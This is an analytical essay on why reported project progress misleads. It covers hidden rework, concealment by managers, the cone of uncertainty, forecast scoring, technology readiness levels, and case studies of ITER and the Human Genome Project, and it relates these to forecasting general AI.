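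Cooper's charts comparing reported and real progress come from his own simulation, and his cases come from his own clients, so neither is independent evidence. Even without an independent test, reported progress must be too high if people count flawed work as done until they find the flaw.

### Flaws that people know about and hide

Cooper's model describes rework that nobody has discovered yet, whereas Ford and Sterman studied rework that people know about and hide. At one large defense contractor, people called the weekly meeting of project team leaders "the liars' club" because everyone kept quiet about being behind schedule. Each leader hoped another would have to confess first, since the whole schedule would then slip and give the rest time to fix their own problems unnoticed.

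A manager who reports 80% instead of 70% misleads the boss but doesn't change the work. Passing on a design with a known error creates more rework, because colleagues unknowingly build on it before the error comes out. Ford and Sterman (2003) add in a companion paper that when one group finds a flaw in work that another has released, developers from both must coordinate before anyone can repair it.

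Keeping quiet about problems makes sense for each manager because it makes the schedule look better, avoids blame and puts off the extra work. An engineer at an electronics company told Ford and Sterman that designers regularly delayed revealing problems because the company's change procedure took so much paperwork. A manager who exposes other people's errors can expect them to retaliate, and the same people will probably work together on the next project. Ford and Sterman treat this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which people who keep meeting can sustain cooperation. Here the managers cooperate by staying silent, which harms the company.

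Ford and Sterman simulated Python twice, once with no concealment before the final tests and once with managers in the earlier phases hiding every flaw they found. The results were:

| | No concealment | Full concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks to finish (39 planned) | 62 | 77 |
| Total work, as a share of the project's scope | 134% | 200% |
| Errors left in the product, as a share of scope | under 1% | 6.8% |

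With errors fully concealed, the simulated project appeared to progress faster for most of the original schedule. Testing then exposed the errors, and the apparent percentage complete fell for ten weeks.

Python finished 23 weeks late even in the version where staff hid no flaws, so ordinary rework caused most of the 38-week delay in the version where they did. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from a simulation. Ford and Sterman estimated that staff hid half of the flaws they found, in order to match the 69 weeks the real project took, but they did not count the hidden flaws. They think many companies hide more.

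### When the delays appeared at a bank

These studies explain how a project can slip late, but most of them started with projects that had, so a larger sample is needed to find out how common the pattern is. *Dynamic Prediction of Delays in Software Projects* (Kula, Greuter and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 4,040 software deliveries by 270 teams at the Dutch bank ING between 2017 and 2021. Each delivery was an "epic", a large piece of functionality that usually takes three to twelve months.

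The teams worked in iterations of one to four weeks. After each one they recorded which work they had finished and which they had pushed into the next. Kula and colleagues divided every epic into ten milestones, each covering a tenth of the planned iterations, and measured how much work the team carried over at each. They then used a clustering algorithm to group epics whose delays rose and fell in similar ways. It produced four groups:

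| Pattern | Epics | Share | Median final delay, as a share of planned duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual until the last few milestones | 1,706 | 44% | 17% |
| Delay peak at the start, recovery in stages, late finish | 1,388 | 36% | 23% |
| Delay grows early, then strong recovery | 540 | 14% | 11% |
| Delay rises and falls throughout | 232 | 6% | 9% |

The four groups add up to 3,866 epics rather than 4,040, and the shares are of the smaller number.

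Late trouble was the most common pattern, but it accounted for less than half of the epics. Another half had clear delays early on. Epics whose delays peaked early also finished later than those that were on time until near the end. On a six-month plan, the median delay is about six weeks for the early-peak group and a little over four for the late one. A manager at ING who worried only about the last 10% would have missed the group with the worst delays, even though those delays were visible earliest.

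The early-peak epics depended on a median of seven other epics, against three or four for the rest, and their developers had more assigned work. Kula and colleagues think this probably caused the early trouble. The epics that slipped late had more incidents and unplanned work, and a larger share of their work had to pass security testing. Kula and colleagues suggest that the incidents and unplanned work caused the late delay, though they say their data can't establish causes. Late discovery of flaws, as in Cooper's model, would fit these epics well, since security testing and incidents both reveal errors.

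ING's teams could also see their progress more clearly than DE-A's programmers could. They checked every few weeks what they had finished, and no one could report progress by dividing time spent by time budgeted. This may be why so many delays showed up early. But the measure counts only work that a team knew was unfinished. Software with a hidden flaw counted as finished, so some epics that looked on schedule for eight milestones may have been accumulating rework that no one had discovered.

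Several things limit how far the ING figures apply elsewhere. They come from one company, whose teams built banking software under a common set of rules. Kula and colleagues kept only completed epics, so abandoned ones are missing. They also dropped epics with fewer than ten iterations and those whose delay was more than two standard deviations from the average. These and other filters reduced the original 7,463 epics to 4,040.

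The ING study's exclusion of extreme cases matters most here because it removes the very long overruns that the 90% syndrome describes. The longest remaining delay is 83% of the planned duration, a range that would include Python's 77% overrun but not Rattlesnake's 138%. The study also measures each epic's delays against its own worst milestone, so the patterns show when an epic slipped most but little about how much it slipped. The study is therefore good evidence that moderate delays often start early, but weak evidence about projects that take twice as long as planned.

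### Research with no final test

Software eventually has to run, which limits how long an error in a progress report can last. Some research has a similar check. Other mathematicians can examine a finished proof, and if they find a flaw, the author has to go back to work. A field that is trying to understand something, or to build a machine with abilities that nobody has fully specified, may have no such check.

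Underestimation and poor visibility both apply fully to open-ended research, because nobody can list all the work. In Abdel-Hamid's simulation, the team discovers the error toward the end, when it can see what it has produced. Researchers with no final test may not discover it, so their estimate of percent complete can stay too high for decades without visibly stalling at 90%.

Undiscovered rework also occurs in research, where it can last longer. If the 100 tasks in the example are never tested, the manager reports 100% after 100 task-efforts and never lowers the figure, though 30 of the tasks are still flawed. Researchers find such flaws when they try to repeat a result or build on it, which may happen soon for a popular result and never for an obscure one. Cooper could estimate a project's real progress from its record of revisions or from similar finished projects. Researchers working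 toward a goal that nobody has reached have no finished project to compare with, and a record of revisions covers only the errors found so far.

Concealment depends more on the setting, because someone has to know about a flaw and have a reason to hide it. That is more likely in a company that has promised a product by a certain date than in a scattered academic field with few shared deadlines.

General AI could have a final test if people agreed on one. A definition with thresholds and a panel to vote on them, like the Forecasting Research Institute's, comes close. But Ford and Sterman note that testing can't catch some mistakes in defining a product, so a chip can meet its specification and still not do what the customer needs. An AI system could pass every test in a definition of AGI and still lack an ability that its users had assumed the definition covered. The developers would then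 have to add that ability after they had reported the project 100% complete.

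## Whether uncertainty shrinks as work proceeds

Late slippage would matter less if forecasts reliably improved as work proceeded. Many managers expect them to, because each finished task removes an unknown. Software engineers use the term "cone of uncertainty" for the claim that the error range of project estimates narrows steadily over the course of a project. If this held for general AI, today's forecasts would be better than those of twenty years ago simply because researchers have done more of the work.

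Barry Boehm drew the cone in his 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*. At its wide end, when a team has only an idea for a product, an estimate may be four times too high or too low. A project that will take 12 months could therefore be estimated at anywhere from 3 to 48 months.

Steve McConnell, who runs the consulting firm Construx, made the diagram famous in a 1996 book. McConnell (2010), in *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty*, gives a width for each milestone:

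| Milestone | Estimate as a multiple of the final result | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Initial concept | 0.25 to 4 | 16 |
| Approved product definition | 0.5 to 2 | 4 |
| Requirements complete | 0.67 to 1.5 | 2.25 |
| User interface design complete | 0.8 to 1.25 | 1.6 |

The last of these milestones comes about 30% of the way through a project's calendar time. McConnell advises organizations not to commit to a date or price before then.

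### Where the numbers came from

Laurent Bossavit, who used the cone when teaching software engineers, assumed that Boehm had compared real estimates with outcomes. In *The Cone of Uncertainty*, a book chapter published on Leanpub, he describes later buying the 1981 textbook and finding a footnote in which Boehm wrote that the ranges were "determined subjectively". Boehm intended them as 80% confidence limits, so the estimate would be within a factor of four in four cases out of five.

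Bossavit then traced how later writers took this opinion for data. In a 1990 journal article, Luiz Laranjeira called Boehm's result "empirically validated" and cited the section that contains the footnote. He then used Boehm's curve to calculate how much design work a team must do to reach a chosen accuracy. McConnell's 1996 book cited Laranjeira's article as research suggesting that estimates improve as the software is defined in more detail. None of these writers had added observations. *The Mysterious Cone of Uncertainty*, a post on the popular programming blog Coding Horror, describes the levels of uncertainty as "statistically predictable".

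Wikipedia's article on the cone listed two later confirmations, which Bossavit checked in a separate note, also called *Cone of Uncertainty*. One had no citation. The other cited a NASA handbook, which puts the limits at the requirements stage at about 0.6 and 1.75 times the estimate. These limits fit the cone's width around that stage quite well. Bossavit objects that they are far from a factor of four, but that factor applies to the initial concept. His stronger objection is that such studies assume from the outset that uncertainty starts high and falls steadily, so they can't reveal a project that stays "about a month" from completion for years.

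The US National Hurricane Center sets the width of the cone on its hurricane maps from the measured errors of its recent forecasts. According to *Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network* (2025), the Atlantic figure for 48 hours ahead fell from 92 nautical miles in 2013 to 67 in 2023. The center can measure these errors because it learns within days where each storm went.

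In 2006 Todd Little published data from real software projects that contradicted the usual reading of the cone, and an argument followed. McConnell holds that the cone shows the best accuracy skilled estimators can reach on a well-run project, and that beyond this it is "only possible to be more lucky". On a badly run project, he says, the uncertainty forms a "cloud" that lasts until the end. Bossavit suspects that McConnell adopted this reading because of the argument, but the white paper is adapted from a book copyrighted in 2006, so he may have held the view already.

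The best-case reading is very hard to test, because estimates that converge fit the cone, estimates that don't converge fit the cloud, and estimates that beat the cone count as luck. But McConnell also makes the useful claim that the range narrows only when people make decisions that remove sources of variation, including decisions about what the product will not do. If they redefine the product later, the range widens again.

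### Scoring a forecast that keeps changing

Testing the cone of uncertainty requires saving every forecast and waiting for the outcome. The forecast-to-actual ratio is the forecast duration or cost divided by the actual value, so 1 is exact and values below 1 are underestimates. *The rise and fall of the Chaos report figures* (Eveleens, 2009) illustrates such forecasts with a long bicycle ride. The rider first expects it to take 7 hours. After 3 hours and 64 km, the rider expects to need 11 more hours, for a total of 14. After 7 hours and 146 km, the rider expects to need another 4.5, for a total of 11.5. The ride takes 11.25 hours, so the three ratios are 0.62, 1.24 and 1.02.

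Tom DeMarco's Estimating Quality Factor (EQF) gives a single score to a whole series of forecasts. *A metric of estimation quality* (1983) presents it as a way to gauge whether an organization's estimating is improving. Lister describes the calculation in *Becoming a Better Estimator*. The manager plots each forecast for as long as it stood, from the start of the project to its end. A perfect forecaster would draw a flat line at the true value. The EQF is the area under that line divided by the area between it and the actual forecasts.

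Suppose a project takes 10 months. Its manager forecasts a total of 6 months during the first four months, 8 months during the next three, and 10 months from then on. The area under the line for the true duration is 10 × 10 = 100. The forecast was wrong by four months for four months and by two months for three, so the area between the forecasts and the true duration is 16 + 6 = 22. The EQF is 100 / 22, or about 4.5. Its inverse, 22%, is the average error as a share of the true duration, weighted by how long each forecast stood.

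According to ACCU's *Estimating by serious people*, slides from a talk to programmers, typical scores are about 4 (an average error of 25%), the highest are 9 or a little more (11%), and the lowest the speaker had seen was 1.8 (56%).

The EQF penalizes underestimates lightly. A project can't finish in the past, so a forecast of its total duration can never be lower than the time already spent. Someone who predicts every morning that the project will finish that day is wrong by half the true duration on average, and still scores 2. Only overestimates can push a duration score below 2. The EQF also can't show whether errors shrank, because it averages them over the whole project. To test the cone, researchers have to look at how the ratios change between the start and the end.

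### What three firms' forecasts looked like

Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, found that the range of uncertainty stayed nearly the same throughout projects at Landmark Graphics, the Houston software company where he worked. The errors in estimated duration followed a lognormal distribution, so a project was as likely to take twice as long as the middle case as it was to take half as long. Since doubling adds more days than halving saves, the average project ran longer than the middle one.

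In 2010 Eveleens and Chris Verhoef compared Landmark's forecasts with those of two organizations they called X and Y. The average errors and the shares of projects that met their first forecast come from Eveleens's 2009 slides.

| | Landmark | Organization Y | Organization X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 121 | 140 | 867 |
| Forecasts | 923 | 667 | 3,767 |
| Quantity forecast | duration | total cost | total cost |
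| Median EQF | 4.7 | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Average error in the median project | 21% | 12% | 233% |
| Pattern | mostly too low | converged on the true value | too high, no convergence |
| Projects that met their first forecast | 5.8% | 59% | 67% |

Organization X had by far the worst forecasts but also the highest share of projects that met them. Its managers counted a project as successful if it stayed within budget, so they added large safety margins. Its typical error was 233%, which means a project that cost $300,000 was typically forecast at about $1 million. Managers had no reason to lower their forecasts as the work went on, since they would lose the margin. The Standish Group, whose Chaos reports are a widely quoted source on software failure, defines success in much the same way, by whether projects met their first forecasts.

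At organization Y, an independent group checked the forecasts. The forecasts converged, and their median score of 8.5 is close to the top of the ACCU yardstick.

Eveleens uses the bicycle ride to show how incentives could produce these differences. A partner phones three times to ask how long the rider will be gone. A rider who wants to be sure of getting home in time gives the longest plausible answers: 10, 18 and 13 hours. One who wants to give good news says 6, 12 and 10.5. The ride takes 11.25 hours in both cases. Both riders have the same information as the honest one throughout, but the cautious rider's last forecast is 16% too high and the other rider's is 7% too low.

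Phillip Armour, a columnist for Communications of the ACM, describes a senior executive at a consultancy who insisted that project managers finish within 10% of their estimates. Armour thinks this would encourage them to overstate the time and money a job needs, because larger estimates are easier to meet. Senior managers, who dislike padding, then try to cut it, which makes the project riskier.

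Forecasts therefore seem to narrow when someone checks them and nobody gains from shifting them, and they may not narrow at all otherwise. This evidence comes from only three organizations, though, and Y may have forecast well for other reasons, such as doing more familiar work. Landmark's figures concern time, while the other two organizations' figures concern money. Still, incentives explain why the errors leaned in one direction and why they persisted, which the idea that uncertainty shrinks with time alone does not. In Kula and colleagues' model of ING's software deliveries, the prediction intervals narrowed as the work passed its milestones, and those teams logged their delays after every iteration.

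All of these records may make forecasts look more accurate than they were. Shape of Code's *multiple estimates for the same project* (2021), a blog post by Derek Jones, points out that the Landmark data cover only completed projects. A cancelled project has no final duration, and so no forecast-to-actual ratio. Projects that never converged are the most likely to be cancelled.

### What a steady error does to the time remaining

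Most people want to know how much longer a project will take, and an error that is modest relative to the whole project can be very large relative to the time remaining. If a manager estimates that a project will take 12 months, and the error stays at 25% of that total, or three months either way, then at the start the error is 25% of the time remaining. At month nine, the manager expects three more months, so the error is 100% of the time remaining, and the project could finish that day or take another six months.

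When a manager reports 75% complete at month nine, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 60% (nine months out of 15) to 100%. After month nine, the early finish dates pass, until the project can only finish late.

The table compares this manager with another, whose error is always 25% of the time remaining:

| Month | Expected months left | First manager: error in months | As a share of time left | Second manager: error in months | As a share of the total |
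|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 | 25% | 3 | 25% |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 13% |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 0.75 | 6% |
| 11 | 1 | 3 | 300% | 0.25 | 2% |

The second manager's errors form a cone, shrinking from 25% of the total to 2%. But the manager judges the remaining work no better at month 11 than at month 0. The total forecast improves only because more of the total has already passed.

An uninformative forecast can also produce half a cone. Bossavit mentions the video game *Duke Nukem Forever* as the kind of project that is due next year for 15 years in a row. Suppose its developers always forecast one more year. The ratio of forecast total duration to actual duration is 1/15, or 0.07, at the start, 0.40 after five years, 0.73 after ten, and 1 after fourteen. The ratio rises steadily, although the developers' estimate of the time left never changes. The forecasts' EQF is about 2.3.

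Similarly, a long history makes forecasts of general AI look more accurate than they are. Suppose a forecaster counts 70 years of AI research so far and expects 20 more, but the field needs 40. The forecast total is 90 years and the true total is 110, a ratio of 0.82, which would be respectable for a software project. But the forecast of the remaining time is half the true figure.

### When nobody can list the work

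In McConnell's account, a project narrows its range of estimates by making decisions. If a team decides that a product will have no mobile version, it removes the uncertainty about building one. Researchers can remove some uncertainty in the same way. If they adopt a definition of AGI that excludes physical work, they no longer have to estimate when a machine will be able to wire a house. But no decision can settle whether a method will work, which is usually the larger unknown in open-ended research. *A Systematic Review of Uncertainties in Software Project Management* (2014), which drew on 27 studies, reports that uncertainty grows as projects become more innovative.

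Armour distinguishes between not knowing a variable's value and not knowing that the variable exists, and he thinks the second kind of ignorance does most to make early estimates unreliable. In Communications of the ACM he describes building software as mainly a matter of discovering knowledge, and says that even in coding, finding out what one doesn't know takes the most time. When researchers discover a requirement that nobody had thought of, their estimate of the total work goes up and percent complete goes down. They know more than before, but the forecast may well become less certain for a while because they now have to estimate a task they know little about.

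For uncertainty to shrink, the work must also provide feedback before it ends. *σ-driven project management* (2022), a blog post, models research that provides none, comparing it to a miner who blasts rock in search of one large diamond and learns nothing until it turns up. The time needed follows a lognormal distribution, as at Landmark, and σ (sigma) sets its spread. At σ = 1.0, about 83% of projects finish within a factor of four of their estimate, which is close to Boehm's starting range. The post treats σ = 1.4 as more typical of a research lab.

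The post's assumptions make it possible to calculate how much longer an unfinished project will take. For a project estimated at 12 months, the median time still needed is:

| Months worked without finishing | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 19 |
| 24 | 14 | 26 |
| 48 | 20 | 37 |

At σ = 1.0, after a year of work without success, the miner's expected wait for the diamond is as long as it was at the start. At σ = 1.4, the expected wait grows from the beginning, because each month without a result makes it more likely that the project is one of the very long ones. According to the post, a manager with other promising projects available should abandon a σ = 1.4 project at 72% of its original estimate, and would then finish only 41% of such projects.

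The post calls this a crude model, and real research does give feedback. Experiments rule out some approaches, and partial results work or fail. But these results narrow a forecast only if they give information about how much work is left. For example, a lemma helps if mathematicians know that the proof needs it, and a higher score on an AI test helps if researchers know how the score relates to the missing abilities. Some research programs grade their technology on a nine-step readiness scale, which would narrow a forecast if each step reliably reduced the expected remaining work.

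Software teams can sometimes reduce the uncertainty in their estimates by measuring what they have produced. *Reducing estimation uncertainty with continuous assessment* (2010) describes a framework that counts the code a team has written and repeatedly feeds the result into COCOMO II, a standard formula for estimating software effort. But such formulas depend on records of how much effort a given amount of code usually took in finished projects, and no such records exist for general AI.

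Working in short cycles reduces uncertainty only about the near term. McConnell says that a team that defines, builds and releases something every few weeks goes through a miniature cone of uncertainty each time, with the ratio of its highest to its lowest estimate falling from 4 to 1.6 within a few days. In exchange, the team gives up the ability to predict what it will have delivered several cycles later. An AI laboratory may similarly be able to forecast its next model fairly well without knowing how many more models it needs to reach general AI.

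Independent checking seems to have helped organization Y, but it is also harder to arrange for general AI, because nobody can calculate a forecast-to-actual ratio until general AI arrives. Bossavit recommends the slip chart, which doesn't require knowing the outcome. It plots each forecast finishing date against the date the forecast was made. If the finishing date moves back by a year every year, the forecasters are getting no closer by their own estimates. If it holds, the estimated time remaining shrinks as time passes. But a stable date is weak evidence of progress on its own, since managers may keep to it while the job grows, as the managers of NASA's DE-A software did.

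## What progress figures were worth in research programmes

NASA introduced technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the 1980s to track progress on technology that nobody had built before and to compare the maturity of very different technologies. At TRL 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. At TRL 4, a component works in a laboratory; at TRL 6, a prototype works in conditions like those it will meet in use; and at TRL 9, the finished system has flown successful missions. Each level describes something that has already happened, so assigning one takes less guesswork than naming a percentage. If the levels also predicted how much time remained, research programs could use them as a percent-complete figure.

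### Readiness levels and late spacecraft

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, examined 28 NASA programs. For each program they had the technology readiness level (TRL) at the start, the first estimate of its duration and its actual duration. They defined slippage as the extra time divided by the first estimate, so a program planned at four years that took six had slipped by 50%.

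A spacecraft has many components at different levels, and the analysis needed one level per program. It used the average of the components' TRLs, weighted by their share of the cost. Averages were rounded down, so 4.62 became 4, on the view that the least mature components caused the delays.

The average slip fell as the starting TRL rose. The table also shows the curve fitted to the largest slip at each level, and what both figures would mean for a program planned to take ten years.

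| TRL at start | Average slip | Largest slip (fitted curve) | A ten-year plan: average outcome | A ten-year plan: worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 209% | 17.8 years | 31 years |
| 5 | 57% | 118% | 15.7 years | 22 years |
| 6 | 20% | 67% | 12.0 years | 17 years |
| 7 | 19% | 38% | 11.9 years | 14 years |
| 8 | 7% | 21% | 10.7 years | 12 years |

At every technology readiness level (TRL), including TRL 4, at least one program finished almost exactly on its first estimate. This surprised Dubos and colleagues, who guessed that managers of the immature programs had built in large margins, but the researchers couldn't tell from their data whether this was so. A program estimated at ten years when it starts at TRL 4 could therefore take anywhere from 10 to about 31 years. The range is much narrower at TRL 8, where little unproven work remains.

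Dubos and colleagues used the spread to recommend schedule margins. For a program starting at TRL 6, a 30% margin leaves a 50% chance of overrunning, a 43% margin leaves a 20% chance, and a 56% margin leaves a 5% chance. These figures are less reliable than they look, because each level had only about six programs and the calculation assumes that slips follow a bell curve.

### Why a TRL is a poor number

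Edmund Conrow, a specialist in project risk, objected to doing any arithmetic on technology readiness levels (TRLs). TRLs are ordinal, meaning that they put stages in order but don't measure how far apart they are. Labelling the levels A to I instead of 1 to 9 would lose no information, and it would make it obvious that they can't be averaged.

In Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, he estimated what the distances might be. As El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, describe the method, he asked experts to compare the maturity of all 36 pairs of levels and scaled the answers so that TRL 9 had the value 9. The result fits a simple curve:

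calibrated value = 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³

On this curve, technology readiness level (TRL) 6 has a calibrated value of about 2.9, less than half its nominal value. Levels 1 to 9 differed from their calibrated values by 166% on average.

Averaging technology readiness levels (TRLs) makes the problem worse. A spacecraft with half its cost in components at TRL 8 and half in components at TRL 2 has a cost-weighted average of 5, the same as one with every component at TRL 5, but it has to wait for technology that exists only as a concept. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that the lowest level in the system might be a better summary than the average, and that analysts should look at which components delay the others.

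Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, examined the same 28 programs. The 2007 paper had reported that its curves accounted for 94% of the variation in average slip and 83% of the variation in the largest slip. Each curve was fitted to five points, one per readiness level, so it left out most of the differences between individual programs. El-Khoury and Kenley report that in 2009 Conrow repeated the calculations of Dubos and colleagues, correcting for the small number of data points, and got 52% and 2%.

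El-Khoury and Kenley criticise calibration by expert judgment because it is hard to know what an expert means by calling TRL 9 two and a half times as mature as TRL 6. They would rather calibrate the scale against something measurable, such as time.

Their own data allow a rough version of this. They list how long 19 NASA aeronautical technologies took to pass from each level to the next, and 12 of these reached TRL 9. For those 12, one can calculate what share of the total development time had passed when the technology reached a given level.

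| Level reached | Level divided by 9 | Conrow's calibrated value, as a share of TRL 9 | Share of eventual time used: median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 4 | 44% | 12% | 26% (11–76%) |
| TRL 5 | 56% | 20% | 38% (13–86%) |
| TRL 6 | 67% | 32% | 53% (25–90%) |
| TRL 7 | 78% | 49% | 62% (33–96%) |
| TRL 8 | 89% | 71% | 94% (66–100%) |

The ranges matter more than the medians. An electrical de-icing system and a technique for photographing airflow both reached TRL 6 after years of work, but by then the de-icing system had used 25% of the time it would eventually take and the airflow technique 90%. A manager could not have seen this difference from the grade. The true ranges are probably wider, since the durations come from interviews held after the fact and the list leaves out abandoned technologies.

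A technology's early speed doesn't help much in predicting its later progress either. El-Khoury and Kenley found that technologies that moved quickly through the first few levels tended to keep moving quickly up to TRL 5, but this link vanished after TRL 6, just as the expensive stages began. They think the link may vanish because the work passes from a research laboratory to a group that builds operational systems. Their best forecasting method, which used each technology's history, reduced the typical error by only 15% compared with giving every technology the same median duration.

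El-Khoury and Kenley also found that the spread in remaining time, measured by the standard deviation, stayed above 10 years up to TRL 5 and dropped to 5.6 years at TRL 6. They took this as support for GAO's advice to wait for TRL 7 before building a product. But the sharp drop comes from the tiltrotor aircraft, which took 22 years to get from TRL 5 to TRL 6. Without it, the spread is 4.6 years at TRL 5 and 4.4 at TRL 6. For the other 11 technologies, the remaining time shrinks faster than the spread, so the spread rises from 47% of the average time remaining at TRL 1 to 73% at TRL 6, much as relative error grows for the manager whose error stays the same size while the end gets nearer.

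Dubos and Saleh wrote in *Spacecraft Technology Portfolio* (2010) that technology maturity alone could not explain how large and how varied the schedule slips were, and they added the number of instruments to their model. In *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data* (2015), Jackson, Ho and colleagues agreed with Conrow that the scale's steps are unequal, have no consistent unit and vary from one technology to another.

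The ordering of technology readiness levels (TRLs) has held up better than the numbers attached to them. In *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (2015), Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, including Conrow, found that following the official advice on technology maturity affected how far US weapon programs slipped behind schedule but not their costs. Finishing the design early, measured by the percentage of drawings ready for release, helped with both. A low TRL is therefore a good reason to expect a delay but a poor basis for estimating its length.

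### Four programs and the dates their figures implied

There are too few programs at the scale of a whole scientific goal for statistics of this kind, but their figures can still be compared with what happened. Each implied date in the table comes from linear extrapolation or from what the people in charge said.

| Program | Progress figure | Finish it implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER fusion reactor | 75.8% of the work to first plasma, end of 2021 | Late 2025 | The 2024 plan starts research operation in 2034 |
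| Human Genome Project | 6% of the letters, October 1998 | About 2120 | Completion announced in 2003 with about 8% missing; the rest came in 2022 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Complete, 1983 | 1983 | Mathematicians closed a large gap in 2004; a computer check followed in 2026 |
| Driverless cars | Near-faultless demonstrations, no percentage | 2017, from a promise made in 2012 | Driverless rides for the public from 2020; more than half a million a week in 2026, with freeways paused |

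### ITER at 75.8%

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. It is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a gas, called a plasma, that is hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. For years its managers measured progress toward "first plasma", the first time the machine would produce a plasma.

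ITER's *Corporate Highlights* for 2021 reported that 75.8% of the work had been done by then. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* says work on the buildings began in 2010. If 75.8% took 12 years, 100% would take 15.8 years and end in late 2025, which matches the official date of December 2025.

Earlier progress figures were also consistent with the 2025 target. ITER was 50.9% complete in late November 2017, which extrapolates to the middle of 2025. In 2019, NucNet's *Success will represent a breakthrough that could secure clean, safe energy* reported that ITER's head, Bernard Bigot, put it at more than 65% and still aimed for 2025. From 2017 to 2021 the figure rose by about six points a year, and at that rate the last 24 points would have taken about four more years.

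An outsider who checked the official date in this way would have found it confirmed several times, although the managers already knew it was wrong. ITER (2024) stated in a summary for journalists that its managers had made clear since October 2020 that first plasma in 2025 was not achievable. ITER also wrote of an "irremediable delay" in the annual report that gave the 75.8% figure.

#### What the percentage covered

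ITER based its progress figure on detailed accounting. ITER's *How do we know where we stand?* describes a master schedule of some 18,000 tasks. Members contribute about 90% of their share as components instead of cash, and ITER does not know what each one pays its contractors. So the members agreed on a value for every task, in a unit of account worth $1,000 in 1989 money, and ITER added up the values of the finished tasks. In effect this was earned value, with agreed values in place of budgeted costs.

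The tasks fell into four groups. The 2021 figures come from ITER's *2021 Financial Report*, which gives two of them.

| Type of work | Share of the total | Done by November 2017 | Done by end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 24% | 93.9% | |
| Manufacturing and buildings | 48% | 54.2% | 87% (manufacturing) |
| Delivery | 8% | about 23% | |
| Assembly and installation | 20% | about 1% | 22% |
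| All work to first plasma | 100% | 50.9% | 75.8% |

In 2017 ITER was half complete with almost nothing assembled. Four years later, assembly had earned only 4.4 of the 20 percentage points assigned to it, so it made up almost two-thirds of the remaining work. Assembly had advanced by about 5 percent of its own total each year since 2017, a rate that would have finished it around 2037. This calculation is crude, since assembly was only getting started and would probably speed up, but it points to a risk of delay that the overall figure did not show.

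The weights also reflected value, which is a poor guide to how long a task will hold up everything else. Factories in several countries can make magnets at the same time, but workers have to assemble the vacuum chamber's nine sections in one pit.

Two other signs of trouble appeared alongside the 75.8%. ITER had passed 63 of its governing council's high-level milestones since 2016, but only five of them in 2021. The plan may have called for fewer that year, which weakens this evidence. ITER was also preparing a new plan, partly to add items that managers had found missing since the last one, so the 18,000 tasks in the denominator did not cover the whole job.

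#### Work that came undone

Some of the finished work was also faulty. In May 2022 a crane lowered the first of the nine sections, weighing 1,380 tonnes, into the pit. In November the organization halted assembly, according to ITER's *Annual Report 2022*. Chlorine left near the welds had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shield, and three sections of the chamber had left the factory with the wrong dimensions at the edges where welders were to join them. The first section had to be lifted back out of the pit. The flaws dated from factory work that was already included as done in the 2021 percentage.

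#### A new plan and a different milestone

The 2024 plan put the start of research operation in 2034. Headlines described a delay of nearly ten years, which is somewhat unfair to ITER because the milestone changed along with the date. The first plasma planned for 2025 was to be a brief test at under 1% of the machine's full current, with major parts still missing. Pietro Barabaschi, who succeeded Bigot, called it "symbolic" in ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation*. In 2034 the machine is to start with those parts in place and go straight on to 27 months of research.

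Later milestones allow a fairer comparison. Full magnetic energy slipped three years, from 2033 to 2036, and operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for large amounts of fusion power, slipped four, from 2035 to 2039. The extra cost was €5 billion.

The 75.8% figure measured progress toward first plasma, a milestone that no longer exists, so it can never reach 100%. It also left out everything after first plasma, so it was never a measure of progress toward a working research machine.

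ITER has done well under its new plan, and it now tracks progress with standard earned value methods. Barabaschi reported a schedule index of 1.0 and a cost index of 1.1 for 2024 and 2025 in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*. By the end of June 2026, ITER had passed 192 top-level milestones against 188 planned. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that ITER installed the sixth section of the chamber in July, almost six months early. Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026) reported that the seventh followed in late November and that the last two are due by the second quarter of 2027.

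ITER also had good early results under its earlier plan, though. Bigot (2017), in *Statement on ITER Progress*, wrote that the project had met every agreed milestone for two years, and warned that the schedule had no contingency. The present plan is more believable because it allows more time for testing and its early record includes actual assembly, which the earlier record did not. But nobody has yet tried running all the systems together.

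### The Human Genome Project at half time

The Human Genome Project set out in October 1990 to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA in 15 years. In October 1998, just past the halfway point, its leaders published a new five-year plan in the journal *Science*. By then the laboratories had finished about 180 million letters, or 6%. At that rate, the whole genome would have taken 133 years, until the 2120s.

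They announced completion in April 2003. Linear extrapolation had been wrong by 120 years, this time in the pessimistic direction.

The same 1998 plan reported that the project had met all its main goals for the previous five years. Both statements were correct, because the leaders had deliberately left most of the human sequencing until late. They spent the early years mapping the chromosomes, sequencing the smaller genomes of yeast and a worm, and making sequencing cheaper. The count of letters left out this work, whereas ITER's percentage counted its preparatory work in full. An observer needed to know whether a figure included preparatory work, because progress halfway through the schedule was bound to look too low if it was left out and too high if it was counted in full.

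Once the machines were ready, the work went much faster. By late 2002 the laboratories could finish more than 1.4 billion letters a year, nearly half a genome. Competition also helped, because Celera, a private company, had announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome within three years.

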